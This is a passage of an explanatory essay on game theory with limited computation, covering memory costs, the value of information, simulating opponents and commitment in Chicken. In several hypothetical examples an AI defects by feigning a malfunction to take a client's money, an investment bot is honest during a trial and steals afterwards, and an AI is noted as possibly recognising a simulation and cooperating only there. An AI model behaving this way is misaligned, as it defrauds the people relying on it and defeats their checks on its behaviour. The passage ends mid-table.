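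Neyman had already found cooperative equilibria by limiting the size of players' automata. Halpern and Pass object that those equilibria use large, complicated automata, which have to remember a series of random moves from the start of the game. These automata are much more complex than tit for tat, and it is hard to believe that they explain why people cooperate.

Cooperation can survive even if only one player is charged for memory. That player uses tit for tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. The charge must be higher, about 0.51 in the 20-round game, because the charged player would otherwise gain by defecting in both of the last two rounds. The table assumes a charge of at least that much.

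| Who pays for memory | What happens | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both play tit for tat | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Only A | B defects in the last round | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Neither | Both always defect | −23.7 | −23.7 |

Making memory free for B alone raises B's payoff slightly and lowers A's by about 1. Making it free for A as well leaves both players much worse off.

However, the charge makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, since the best reply to a player who always defects is to do the same, and that takes no memory either. Two players who would have defected anyway lose nothing when memory becomes free. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010) shows more generally that, in games that repeat forever, as the price of memory approaches zero, the possible equilibrium payoffs include every feasible combination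 that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. A small price on memory may therefore rule out very little, although Rubinstein and Abreu had found a smaller set of equilibrium payoffs in their machine games.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) describes another case in which a better memory hurts everyone. Alice has $10 and can let an investment bot manage it after a free trial. If the bot invests the money honestly, Alice ends up with $20 and the bot earns $8 in fees. The bot could instead steal the $10, but if it tries this during the trial, Alice catches it and it gets nothing.

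If the bot can't remember whether the trial is over, its best policy is to be honest every time. Alice knows this, so she trusts the bot. A bot with a good memory would behave well in the trial and then take the $10, so Alice keeps her money. The better memory therefore leaves Alice $10 and the bot $8 worse off. Berker and colleagues prove that perfect memory can destroy almost all of both players' payoffs in such games, but that it never lowers the best payoff a lone player can achieve, since that player can ignore what it remembers.

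### When telling the whole truth is too expensive

A price on computing also undermines the revelation principle, a standard tool for designing auctions, votes and other mechanisms. The principle concerns games in which players can communicate with a trusted mediator. For any equilibrium of such a game, there is another mediator with whom it is an equilibrium for players to report all their private information truthfully and then follow the mediator's suggestions. A designer can therefore consider only mechanisms that ask people for the truth.

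Halpern and Pass give a counterexample in which two players each hold an n-digit binary number. The numbers are either identical or agree in at most k places, where k is much smaller than n. The players get 1 if they work out whether their numbers are the same while sending fewer than k + 2 digits, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the numbers have 1,000 digits and k is 10. If each player sends the first 11 digits, the mediator can compare them and announce the answer, because different numbers can't match in 11 places. This is an equilibrium in which the players always succeed. But a player who sent all 1,000 digits would get 0 whatever the mediator did, so sending them all can't be an equilibrium.

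Conitzer and Sandholm had made a similar point in 2004. The revelation principle fails in a fairly limited way in this example, since the players still tell the truth but omit most of it. A designer could still get truthful reports by asking for less information. But the designer can no longer ignore how much to ask for, and deciding that may be the hard part.

### Random enough to fool the opponent

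If an opponent must make an effort to spot patterns, imperfect randomness may be good enough. Halpern and Pass apply this to a finding by Walker and Wooders (2001) that professional tennis players switch too often between serving left and serving right.

The model relies on a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short string of random digits into a much longer one. No program below a certain size and running time can predict the next digit of the output much better than chance. These generators exist if certain problems, such as factoring the product of two large primes, are as hard as they seem.

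In the model, the receiver gains a point from the server for guessing a serve correctly, loses one for guessing wrongly, and can decline to guess. The server can use a short random string without lowering its payoff, but using more randomness lowers it a lot. Suppose there are 100 serves, and the receiver could guess each correctly with a probability of at most 0.501. Guessing every time would gain the receiver at most 0.2 points on average. If the effort of guessing lowers the receiver's payoff by more than that, the receiver does best not to guess, and the server has no reason to randomise any better.

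This equilibrium exists only if using the short random string doesn't lower the server's payoff at all. If it did, the server would do better by always serving left against a receiver who wasn't guessing, and the equilibrium would disappear, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

The model also explains why servers get away with imperfect randomness better than it explains their particular mistake, which is switching sides too often. That pattern is easy to exploit. A receiver who always guessed the opposite of the last serve would gain about 20 points over 100 serves against a server who switched 60% of the time. The effort of guessing would have to be very large to make that unattractive.

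If the receiver can compute more, the server needs a better generator, and this kind of competition may never reach an equilibrium. Halpern and colleagues, whose puzzle-solving contest has no equilibrium, found another game without one, in which players have a fixed time limit and a finite set of programs. Two players first play matching pennies. Each program then prints as many characters as it can in its remaining steps, and the one that prints more earns a bonus of 1. Generating a random digit takes at least one step. A player who randomises would therefore do better to choose a fixed best reply and use the extra step for printing, so no equilibrium exists, for the same reason as in rock-paper-scissors. The game deducts nothing from payoffs for computing, and randomising puts a player at a disadvantage only because it uses time that could have gone to printing.

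Another of their games does have an equilibrium, but the equilibrium depends on how much the players can compute. Both receive the same puzzle. If only one solves it, that player gets 1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise, both get 0. With unlimited free computing, the only equilibrium is for both to solve it, and they get 0. If the puzzle is too hard for any program the players can use, both may as well write down a random answer, and they still get 0.

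Now suppose that players can solve the puzzle, but at a price. If the price is above 1, neither solves it and both get 0. If the price falls to 0.5, each player should solve the puzzle whatever the other does, since this earns 0.5 instead of 0 if the other fails and −0.5 instead of −1 if the other succeeds. Both solve it and get −0.5. Easier computing has again left both players worse off, and this time the price of solving is also deducted from their payoffs.

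### Forgetting on purpose

If a player uses tit for tat because extra memory would lower its payoff, it has chosen not to keep track of the round. Defecting would be better in round 20, but the player can't tell round 20 from any earlier round in which the other player has just cooperated. This makes it harder to say what a best reply is at a given moment, because the player's choice of program determines which moments it can tell apart.

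In ordinary game theory, a sequential equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be a best reply at every point the game could reach, given the player's beliefs about how it got there. It is stricter than Nash equilibrium, which allows empty threats at points the players never reach. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass adapt the idea to players who choose programs and may rationally forget. Their "ex ante" version applies to players who commit to a program, and their "interim" version applies to players who can reconsider.

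The two can conflict even for a lone player. Suppose a player will receive a 0 or a 1 with equal probability and can choose between two programs. The simple program handles 1 well but not 0. The full program handles both, but its extra states lower the payoff by 0.75 on either input.

| Program | Payoff on 0 | Payoff on 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Full | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

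The simple program is better at the start, but after receiving a 0 the player would prefer the full one. A player who plans to switch whenever a 0 arrives is in effect using the full program from the start, and averages 2.75. The simple program is therefore an ex ante equilibrium but not an interim one, and a player who can reconsider does worse than one who can't.

The conflict arises because the extra states lower the player's payoff even when they go unused. If the 0.75 deduction applied only when a 0 arrived, planning to switch would average 3.125, and the player would choose that plan from the start. Halpern and Pass prove that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide whenever the deduction for a run depends only on what happens in that run, as it does with running time. They also point out that a player can't acquire new hardware halfway through a computation, so it seems reasonable to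 rule out switches to programs with more states. People do most of their thinking about an unusual case when it arises, so such conflicts may be uncommon for them.

Lowering players' payoffs for using memory can also make bad outcomes stable. Suppose Alice can stop, which gives her and Bob 1 each, or continue. If she continues, Bob chooses whether they get 3 each or 0 each. In the ordinary sequential equilibrium, Bob would choose 3 each, so Alice continues. But in Halpern and Pass's machine version, it is also an equilibrium for both players to use a program that halts at once. Halting counts as stopping for Alice and as choosing 0 each for Bob, so the game ends at Alice's move and they get 1 each.

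This bad equilibrium passes both the ex ante and the interim test, because Bob's program never reads Alice's move and so never reaches a state in which he knows that she continued. Extra states reduce his payoff, which gives him a reason not to read it. If the reduction is moderate, there is also an equilibrium in which each player gets 3. The bad equilibrium depends on which move a player makes by staying silent, and Halpern and Pass leave open how a modeller should decide that.

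### Do people cooperate because counting is hard?

People often cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a known end. Halpern and Pass argue that simple assumptions about the cost of computing can explain this and other puzzling behaviour, at least qualitatively, without a complicated psychological theory. Their main example is tit for tat with a charge for using memory, but it fits the evidence poorly.

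Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. In every experiment, participants learned to cooperate up to a certain round, as long as the other player did, and then to defect for the rest of the game. In most games from the earlier experiments, cooperation in the last round was close to zero or soon fell to a low level. People who behave like this are keeping track of the rounds. Once participants had settled into this pattern, they defected earlier as they gained experience, which is the direction backward induction predicts.

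Participants cooperated more in longer games, which researchers often attribute to the difficulty of reasoning backwards through many rounds. But a longer game also makes cooperation more valuable. When Embrey and colleagues compared two games of different lengths in which cooperation was equally valuable, participants cooperated at similar rates in the first round.

The theory also relies heavily on discounting. A laboratory game is over so quickly that the last round should matter about as much as the first. Without discounting, tit for tat is stable only if the charge for memory is at least 2, which is two-thirds of what a player earns from a round of mutual cooperation. Halpern and Pass say their argument still works without discounting if the charge grows without limit as the game gets longer, but the memory needed to count rounds grows slowly. Counting to 1,000 takes only about twice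 as many binary digits as counting to 20.

Thinking costs could still explain why cooperation breaks down so slowly. Simulations by Embrey and colleagues suggest that when the payoffs favour cooperation, some of it may survive even after a great deal of experience. Perhaps people can count the rounds easily but find it hard to work out how early to defect, and machine games leave out the cost of working that out.

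Halpern and Pass propose testing their explanation directly by showing players a counter with the number of rounds left. If players behaved differently with the counter, that would suggest remembering the round takes effort. But the counter might also change their behavior by drawing attention to the end of the game, so the experiment would need a comparison group that is reminded of the end but sees no running count. The counter may have little effect in the last round, where most participants already defect.

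Researchers can also make memory scarcer by giving participants a separate task that uses up some of their mental resources. Duffy and Smith (2014) did this in *Cognitive load in the multi-player prisoner's dilemma game* and found that the size of the load affected how participants played. This supports the general idea that limits on thinking affect strategy. But a distracting task makes every kind of reasoning harder, including predicting what the other players will do, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of counting.

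## When an opponent knows that you can find out more

Driver A's loss in Chicken has a much older counterpart in Antoine Cournot's model of a market with two producers. Each producer decides how much of the same good to make, and the price falls as their total output rises. Suppose the good costs nothing to make and its price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units made. If one producer makes q units, the other earns the most by making (12 − q)/2. When they choose without seeing each other's output, each makes 4 units and sells them for $4 each, for a profit of $16.

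Now suppose one producer, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing its own. The leader knows that the follower will make half of what remains of the 12 units, so it maximizes its profit by making 6. The follower then makes 3, the price falls to $3, and the leader earns $18 and the follower $9. The follower earns $7 less than before, even though the information it received was free and accurate.

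| | Leader makes | Follower makes | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower can't see, and the leader knows it | 4 | 4 | $16 | $16 |
| Leader makes more, but the follower doesn't notice | 6 | 4 | $12 | $8 |
| Follower can see, and the leader knows it | 6 | 3 | $18 | $9 |

The middle row splits the follower's $7 loss into a $1 gain and an $8 loss, though it isn't an equilibrium. Once the leader has made 6 units, seeing them is worth $1 to the follower, who can cut output from 4 to 3 and earn $9 instead of $8. Good's theorem guarantees that this gain is never negative, because the leader's behaviour is held fixed. But the leader makes 6 units only because it knows that the follower will see them, and that choice costs the follower $8.

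The follower would like to announce that it will make 4 units whatever it sees. If the leader believed this, it would go back to making 4. But as Bertschinger and colleagues point out, the follower can't credibly promise to ignore what it has seen. The leader knows that once it has made 6 units, sticking to 4 would lower the follower's profit from $9 to $8.

The follower observes the leader's output, but calculating it would do the same harm, because the harm depends only on the leader expecting the follower to know the figure and act on it. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* describes competitors as a part of the environment that may change because someone investigates another part. The usual assumption that the state of the world is independent of an agent's acts then fails.

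Observing the leader's move may not hurt the follower if the signal is slightly noisy. Bertschinger and colleagues describe a simplified version of the market in which each producer has only two possible moves. If the follower can't see the leader's move, both get 4. If it sees the move perfectly, the leader gets 5 and the follower 2. But if there is any chance of a misleading signal, the only equilibrium without randomising is the one in which both get 4, a result they credit to Bagwell. In such an equilibrium the follower is already sure what the leader will do, so it attributes any surprising signal to noise and ignores it. The leader then gains nothing by moving first. However, the game also has equilibria in which the players randomise, and one of these stays close to the leader's preferred outcome when there is little noise, so the follower can't rely on noise to protect it.

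### Information that nobody knows you have

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the usual way of describing such losses, which compares the equilibria of two separate games, one in which the player has the information and one in which the player doesn't. Neyman argues for comparing both situations within one larger game, and proves that a player who alone gets finer information can't be worse off in equilibrium under that comparison. Whitmeyer (2020), in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, summarises the result this way: information can't hurt a player if the others are unaware that the player has it.

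We can check this in the producers' market. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 50% chance that the follower can see its output. The leader then does best to make 4.8 units. A follower who can see this makes 3.6 units and earns about $13. A follower who can't see works out that the leader will make 4.8 units, so it makes and earns the same amount. The leader's suspicion therefore lowers the follower's profit by $3, whether or not the follower can actually see.

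Neyman's result identifies the source of the loss, but many agents still face the comparison that Neyman rejects. A follower that openly buys access to the leader's production figures changes the leader's beliefs as well as its own information. It therefore has to compare a market in which everyone knows it can see the figures with one in which everyone knows it can't. Buying access secretly would avoid the loss only if the leader didn't suspect it.

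Other people may also respond to what an agent knows by telling it less. Whitmeyer studies games in which an informed sender chooses a message and a receiver then acts on it. For example, an employer might learn about job applicants from how much education they choose to get. If both sides see the result of a free test before the sender chooses, the receiver learns something from the test, but the sender may then choose a less revealing message.

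Whitmeyer compares the receiver's best equilibria with and without the test, in games where the receiver cares about the message only for the information it carries. If there are only two possible states of the world, such as a good applicant and a bad one, the test never hurts the receiver. With three or more states and three or more acts, the receiver can lose more from the worse messages than it gains from the test.

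*On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) considers an outsider, the "maven", who knows something relevant to a game that others are playing and can change its equilibria by passing on information. The paper defines the set of outcomes that the maven could turn into the only equilibrium, and uses it to calculate what the maven's information is worth. In the producers' market, if an outsider could reveal the leader's output to the follower, the leader would pay up to $2 for the disclosure and the follower would pay up to $7 to prevent it.

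### How common is harmful information?

Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues (2003) show that more information can't hurt anyone if one feasible outcome is the best for every player at once. That outcome is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information is better for any player. If the feasible payoffs do not include such an outcome, some game with those payoffs has a player who would prefer less information. The producers' market fails the condition because the leader and the follower have different best outcomes.

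Bertschinger and colleagues prove a theorem that sounds more alarming. Generically, every game can have a negative marginal value of information. "Generically" rules out exceptional games in which certain quantities happen to line up exactly. The marginal value compares two effects of a small change to the game:

marginal value of information = change in the player's expected payoff / change in the amount of information

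The value of information is negative if a change to the game gives the player less information but a higher payoff, or more information but a lower payoff. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that such a change exists unless payoff and information rise fastest in exactly the same direction, which would usually be a coincidence.

However, the theorem also applies to a player with no opponent. Suppose an agent can do nothing or take a risk that pays 1 in a good state and loses 2 in a bad one, and the two states are equally likely. The agent can use one of two tests:

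| | Says "good" in a bad state | Says "bad" in a good state | Information | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.40 bits | 0.250 |
| Test 2 | 5% | 35% | 0.32 bits | 0.275 |

Test 2 carries less information by the standard measure (how much a result reduces uncertainty about the state on average), but it makes fewer of the most damaging errors. The theorem allows any small change to a test, whereas Blackwell's result covers only added noise, and adding noise to Test 1 can't produce Test 2.

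The theorem therefore shows that a single number is a poor guide to how useful information is, but it doesn't show that rivals often make information harmful. In a further, more relevant result, Bertschinger and colleagues give conditions under which a small change reduces the amount of information and makes every player better off. They expect such changes to be common in games with more adjustable features than players. No such change exists if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, because one player's gain is then another's loss.

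### Buying a chance of the truth

Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, add an informant, or "oracle", to ordinary games. Player A chooses how much to pay the oracle for a chance to learn B's move before making its own. The more A pays, the more likely the oracle is to answer. The oracle either tells the truth or stays silent. B knows what the oracle charges but not whether it has answered.

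In most of the games that Young and Belmonte examine, A does better when information is cheaper. This game is an exception:

| | B plays left | B plays right | B stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays left** | 4, −1 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A plays right** | 0, 2 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

A wants to match B's move, and B wants to avoid a match. With no oracle, both choose left or right at random, so A averages 2 and B averages 0.5. If A always learned B's move, A would always match it and B would lose 1 by playing. B would therefore stay out, and both would get 0.

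A small chance of learning B's move does not hurt A. If A learns the move with probability p, B expects 0.5 − 1.5p from playing, so B is willing to play if p is at most 1/3 and stays out if it is higher. If A could learn the move for free exactly a third of the time, and B still played, A would average 2.67.

The oracle's price limits how much A will buy. Suppose the oracle charges in proportion to the probability of an answer, with a guaranteed answer costing c. If c is above 2, A buys nothing and averages 2. If c is below 2, A buys a one-third chance of an answer, and B plays with probability c/2, which leaves A with no reason to buy more or less. A's average payoff after paying the oracle is c. So if c falls from 2 to 0.5, A's payoff also falls from 2 to 0.5, and B's falls from 0.5 to 0.

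A can benefit from a different pricing scheme. Young and Belmonte use one in which the first small chance of an answer is cheap and each further increase costs more. As prices fall, A's payoff first rises from 2 to about 2.33, because A buys some information without driving B away. As prices fall further, B stays out more often and A's payoff drops towards 0.

Young and Belmonte define the value of information as the rate at which A's payoff rises with the probability of an answer, holding B's strategy fixed. They show that this value is never negative in their games. It isn't negative in this game either, although A would be better off without a cheap oracle.

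### Paying to run a copy of the other player

When the other player is a program, an agent with a copy of it can be its own oracle. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse games in which one player can do this at a price. They start with an ordinary game for two players and give one of them, the simulator, an extra option. The simulator can pay a simulation cost c, learn exactly what the other player will do, and make the best reply. If the other player has chosen action b, the payoffs from simulating are:

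simulator's payoff = max over a of u₁(a, b) − c

simulated player's payoff = u₂(a\*, b), where a\* is the simulator's best reply to b

The simulated player knows that its opponent can simulate it, but it either can't tell a simulation from the real game or can't act on the difference.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting a company's AI manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and the company split. But the company may have instructed the AI to defect by pretending to malfunction and taking all $150,000. The company then shares some of the AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what it will do. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

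| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates it** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium, because the company would defect if she trusted it. With the last row, there is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Let d be the probability that the AI defects. Alice will mix trusting and simulating only if they are worth the same to her:

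25(1 − d) − 100d = 25(1 − d) − 7

This gives d = 0.07, so the AI defects 7% of the time. Let t be the probability that Alice trusts the AI without checking. The company gets 25 if the AI cooperates and 150t on average if it defects, so the company will mix only if t = 1/6. Alice therefore simulates with probability 5/6. Her average payoff is 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, or $16,250, and the company's is $25,000. If Alice couldn't simulate the AI, both would get nothing.

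The company can't always be honest in this equilibrium. If the AI never defected, Alice would have no reason to pay for a simulation, and the company would then do better by defecting. Without a simulation, Alice would lose $100,000 in 7% of cases, so simulating saves her $7,000 on average, which is exactly what it costs. Kovařík and colleagues prove that a simulation's expected benefit equals its cost in any equilibrium where the simulator simulates only some of the time.

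Lowering the price of simulation doesn't make Alice simulate more often. Her probability of simulating, 5/6, depends only on the company's payoffs, which the price doesn't affect. If the price fell to $1,000, she would still simulate five times out of six, but the AI would defect only 1% of the time, and her average payoff would rise to $23,750. The company would still average $25,000. If the price were above $20,000, this equilibrium would disappear, because Alice would do better to walk out.

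Alice benefits from the company's knowledge that she can check, whereas the leader's knowledge hurt the follower in the producers' market. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of her result. Suppose that if the simulated player could openly commit to an action first, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium. Then, apart from some games with ties, the option to simulate creates an equilibrium that is better for both than any they had before, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The players may not reach that equilibrium, because even when Alice can simulate, it is still an equilibrium for the AI always to defect and for Alice to walk out without checking.

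### A simulator who would rather not have the option

Simulation in effect lets the other player commit to a move first. That helped Alice because the company would commit to cooperating. In another of the researchers' examples, it helps the other player at the simulator's expense. Here A is the simulator:

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

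Whatever A does, B gets 1 more by playing left than by playing right. A expects this and plays down, so A gets 2 and B gets 1. This is the only equilibrium without simulation.

If B expects A to simulate, B plays right, because A would answer left with down, giving B 1, and right with up, giving B 2. A then gets 1 instead of 2. Having the option to simulate makes A worse off, even though the simulation is free and accurate and A can choose not to run it. The option's gross value, compared with the original equilibrium, is −1.

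When simulation is free, the original equilibrium still exists, because A gains nothing by simulating a player who always plays left. But it is fragile, because if there is any chance that B will play right by mistake, A does better to simulate, and B then has a reason to play right on purpose. Charging A a small price c to simulate makes the original equilibrium more stable, because A will not pay to guard against a very unlikely mistake. The equilibrium that is bad for A also still exists at this price. In it, A simulates half the time and averages 1 − c/2. A therefore loses only if the players end up in that equilibrium. If someone paid A to simulate, A would always do it, and the original equilibrium would disappear. Similarly, paying one driver in Chicken to simulate the other would leave only the equilibrium in which the simulator swerves.

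A simulator can't be made worse off in this way if the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, whatever simulation costs, the simulator does at least as well as in the original game and the other player does no better. Suppose B picks a number from 1 to 10 and A tries to guess it, with the loser paying the winner $1. Without simulation, A loses 80 cents a game on average. With free simulation, A always wins $1. B can't make A worse off than before, because A can always ignore the simulation and guess at random. In the commitment game, by contrast, B's switch to right makes B better off and A worse off than they were originally.

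### A stolen password

Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose A proposes a joint business to B. If B agrees, the business succeeds and each player is due 100. B then locks the money in an account with a four-letter password. A can leave the account alone or try to guess the password and steal the money. Guessing correctly would give A 200 and B −10, while guessing wrong would send A to jail, for a payoff of −999.

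There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation A does not guess and both get 100. But simulating B would reveal the password and raise A's payoff by 100. If simulation costs less than 100 and A can wait until B has agreed, A will simulate B and steal the money. B foresees this and refuses the proposal, so both get nothing.

The outcome is slightly different if A must decide whether to simulate before learning B's answer, as in the simulation game defined above. B can't refuse every time, because A would then stop simulating and B would do better to agree. In equilibrium, B agrees with probability c/100, A simulates with probability 10/11, and the average payoffs are c for A and 0 for B. A's payoff again equals the price of the information, as it did with the oracle that charged in proportion to the probability of an answer. Both players would do better if simulation were too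 expensive to use.

### When a copy cannot reproduce a coin toss

The password example assumes that a simulation reveals B's exact action, even if B chose it at random. That is realistic if a program gets its random numbers from a formula and the simulator knows the starting value, but less so if the program gets them from a physical source that the simulator can't copy. Kovařík and colleagues note that whether their assumption makes sense depends on the setting.

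If a simulation reveals only the probabilities of B's actions, the password is safe. A would learn only that B picks four letters at random, which A already knew. The business goes ahead, and both players get 100 again.

The limit on simulation that rescues the joint business removes Alice's protection in the trust game. The company could use an AI that defects 20% of the time, based on a coin toss that her programmer can't reproduce. Trusting this AI is worth 25 × 0.8 − 100 × 0.2 = 0 to Alice, the same as walking out. The company has no reason to offer her better odds, because its own payoff rises with the chance of defection up to 20%. Alice can therefore expect to gain nothing from trusting the AI even after a simulation, so she won't pay $7,000 for one and walks out as she did before.

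### Neither free nor too expensive

An intermediate price for simulation may be best for both players. Kovařík and colleagues show this by combining two of the games above. Alice can walk out or trust Bob, who then chooses between a joint business with a password and a number-guessing game that heavily favours him. In the guessing game, Bob wins 150 from Alice unless she has simulated him, in which case she wins 150 from him. In the joint business, each gets 100 unless Alice steals the money. If she does, Bob is no better off than if he had refused to play.

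If simulation costs too much, Bob will choose the guessing game, so Alice walks out. If it is free, Alice will win the guessing game and rob the business, so Bob walks out. If it costs 101, simulation is worthwhile for Alice when Bob is likely to choose the guessing game, where it raises her payoff by 300, but not when she would use it only to rob the business, where it raises her payoff by 100. In equilibrium, Bob chooses the business more than 99% of the time and Alice simulates a quarter of the time. She averages about 99 and he averages about 75, whereas both would get nothing if simulation were free.

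A designer who could set how much payoff a player loses by simulating would therefore need to know a lot about the game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to tell, for games in general, whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. The simulation game itself is often easier to solve. If simulating takes little from the player's payoff and the payoffs have no ties or other special patterns, a computer can find all the simulation game's equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. However, the comparison also requires the equilibria of the original game, which can still be hard to find.

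### Fake code and visible intentions

In practice, Alice would have to be sure that the company had given her the program it would actually run. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the company could supply fake code or change the code afterwards. It may also want to protect its trade secrets. A capable AI might notice that it was in a simulation and cooperate only there, in which case Alice would pay $7,000 for false reassurance. Their model also assumes that only one player can simulate and that the simulation is never wrong.

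Halpern and Pass relax both of those restrictions in work on "translucent" players. Each player tentatively chooses a strategy, and if it decides to switch, there is some chance that the other player will notice. Kovařík and colleagues describe this as free but unreliable simulation that both players are always running. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, suppose both players intend to cooperate, and each will defect if it notices that the other has changed its mind. A player who switches to defecting gets 5 if the other doesn't notice and −3 if it does. If the chance of being noticed is at least 1/4, switching yields on average no more than the 3 from cooperating. Even quite unreliable simulation can therefore support cooperation in a game played only once.

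Kovařík and colleagues also assume that a simulator always plays its best reply to what it learns, which rules out threats. This assumption hurts A in the game where B switches to playing right. If A could commit to playing down regardless of what the simulation showed, B would do best to play left, and A would get 2 again.

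## Limiting one's own reasoning as a commitment in Chicken

Losing the ability to simulate would protect a simulator as well as a commitment to ignore the result, as long as the other player knew about the loss. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that bargainers can gain power over an opponent by limiting their own options.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn applied the idea to Chicken in *On Escalation* (1965). According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he saw escalation between states as a "competition in risk-taking" much like the teenagers' game. Kahn's skilful driver gets into the car visibly drunk, wears very dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is moving fast.

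Wearing dark glasses differs from throwing away the wheel because the driver gives up information rather than an option. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online essay about the book, has another example in which a player benefits from not receiving information. Two people parachute separately into unknown mountains, each with a map and a radio, and have to find each other. One person's radio can transmit but not receive, so that person can announce a position and sit down, and the other has to do all the walking.

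A driver who gets drunk gives up some of the ability to work out a reply. A driver who has a copy of the other car's program but can't run it is limited in the same way, and this may affect the opponent just as a missing steering wheel would.

### What a driver gains by not computing

In the game of Chicken from the first section, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. B's programmer knows what kind of driver A is.

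| What B's programmer knows about A | What B does | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A will compute B's move and best-respond | Goes straight | 1 | 4 |
| A can't compute B's move and might do either | Swerves half the time | 2 | 2 |
| A can't compute B's move and will go straight | Swerves | 4 | 1 |
| A can't compute B's move and will swerve | Goes straight | 1 | 4 |

Losing the ability to compute raises A's payoff from 1 to 2 if the drivers then settle on the mixed equilibrium. To get 4, A also needs B to be sure that A will go straight. A driver who is too drunk to think but swerves out of habit does no better than a sober one.

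If B can compute A's move, A can make B swerve without having a reckless habit. A knows that B will fit its move to A's, so A's best choice is to go straight. The drivers' roles are reversed, and B's computing now lowers B's own payoff.

A driver without a steering wheel would also get 4, but a driver who has only stopped predicting the other car can still steer around a child in the road. Limiting one's reasoning about an opponent can therefore be a more selective commitment than removing an option, though also a less secure one.

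### Seen, permanent and answered

Kahn pointed out that the driver who throws away the wheel has a problem if the opponent isn't watching. In the classic example, the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Russians have built a device that will automatically start a worldwide nuclear war if anyone attacks them, but it deters nobody because it is secret (The India Forum, 2025).

In Chicken, secretly limiting one's own reasoning can be worse than not limiting it. If B still believes that A will compute B's move, B goes straight. If A has stopped computing and also goes straight, A gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by swerving.

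It is also not enough for B to suspect that A has committed. Let w be the probability B assigns to A being a driver who goes straight without computing, and suppose that otherwise A is a thinker who best-responds to B's move. If B swerves, A goes straight in both cases and B gets 1. If B goes straight, B gets 4 against the thinker and 0 against the other driver, for an expected payoff of 4(1 − w). B should therefore swerve only if w is above 3/4. As war with Iraq approached, an article in the Los Angeles Times (1991) complained that American generals and politicians were openly undermining the president's threats, and warned that in Chicken "a dubious commitment is as good as none at all". With these payoffs, that is true of any commitment that B thinks is less than 75% likely to be real.

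The limit must also last until B can no longer change course. If A wears a blindfold but would lift it at the last moment, see B coming and swerve, B has no reason to give way. The same is true if an operator deletes a program's prediction routine but keeps a backup. Halpern and Pass found this difference between players who commit to a program and players who can reconsider.

Reasoning is especially hard to switch off because some conclusions take very little of it. Even if driver A can't run B's program, A can still see B's car 20 metres away and infer that it isn't turning. To avoid being tempted to swerve, A would have to give up easy inferences as well as hard ones.

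Finally, B has to be able and willing to respond. In *Rebel Without a Cause*, the drivers race towards a cliff and the first to jump out loses. According to the New Statesman, one of them goes over the edge because his sleeve catches in the car door, so no commitment by the other driver could have made him jump.

B may also have a reason to refuse. If giving way would encourage later opponents to try the same trick, and so lower B's future payoffs by more than 1, B does better to crash. A driver who counted on B to protect its own immediate payoff will then crash too.

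### The tyranny of the weak

A player with limited reasoning can do more than hold a fixed course. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies repeated games between a player with unlimited reasoning and one who has to use a connected finite automaton. The opponent's moves can always take a connected automaton from any state to any other, so nothing the opponent does has permanent consequences.

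Gilboa and Samet proved that, because the unlimited player can experiment, it has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever machine it faces. It tries different moves until it has a working model of the machine, repeats the cycle of moves with the highest payoff, and tests the model again at longer and longer intervals. If players care only about their average payoff over an endless game, these experiments do not lower its payoff.

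This wouldn't work without connectedness. One machine might go straight forever after the first time its opponent goes straight, and another might do so after the first time its opponent swerves. A single experiment could therefore do lasting harm, and no opening move is safe against both machines.

Having a dominant strategy makes the unlimited player predictable, which a limited opponent can exploit. In repeated Chicken, the limited player can use a one-state machine that always goes straight. After some crashes, the unlimited player works this out and swerves forever, earning 1 per round while the machine earns 4.

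The prisoner's dilemma allows a subtler kind of extortion. With the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, −3 each if both defect, and 5 against −5 if only one defects), suppose the weaker player uses this machine, starting in state 1:

| State | Machine's move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | 2 | 3 |
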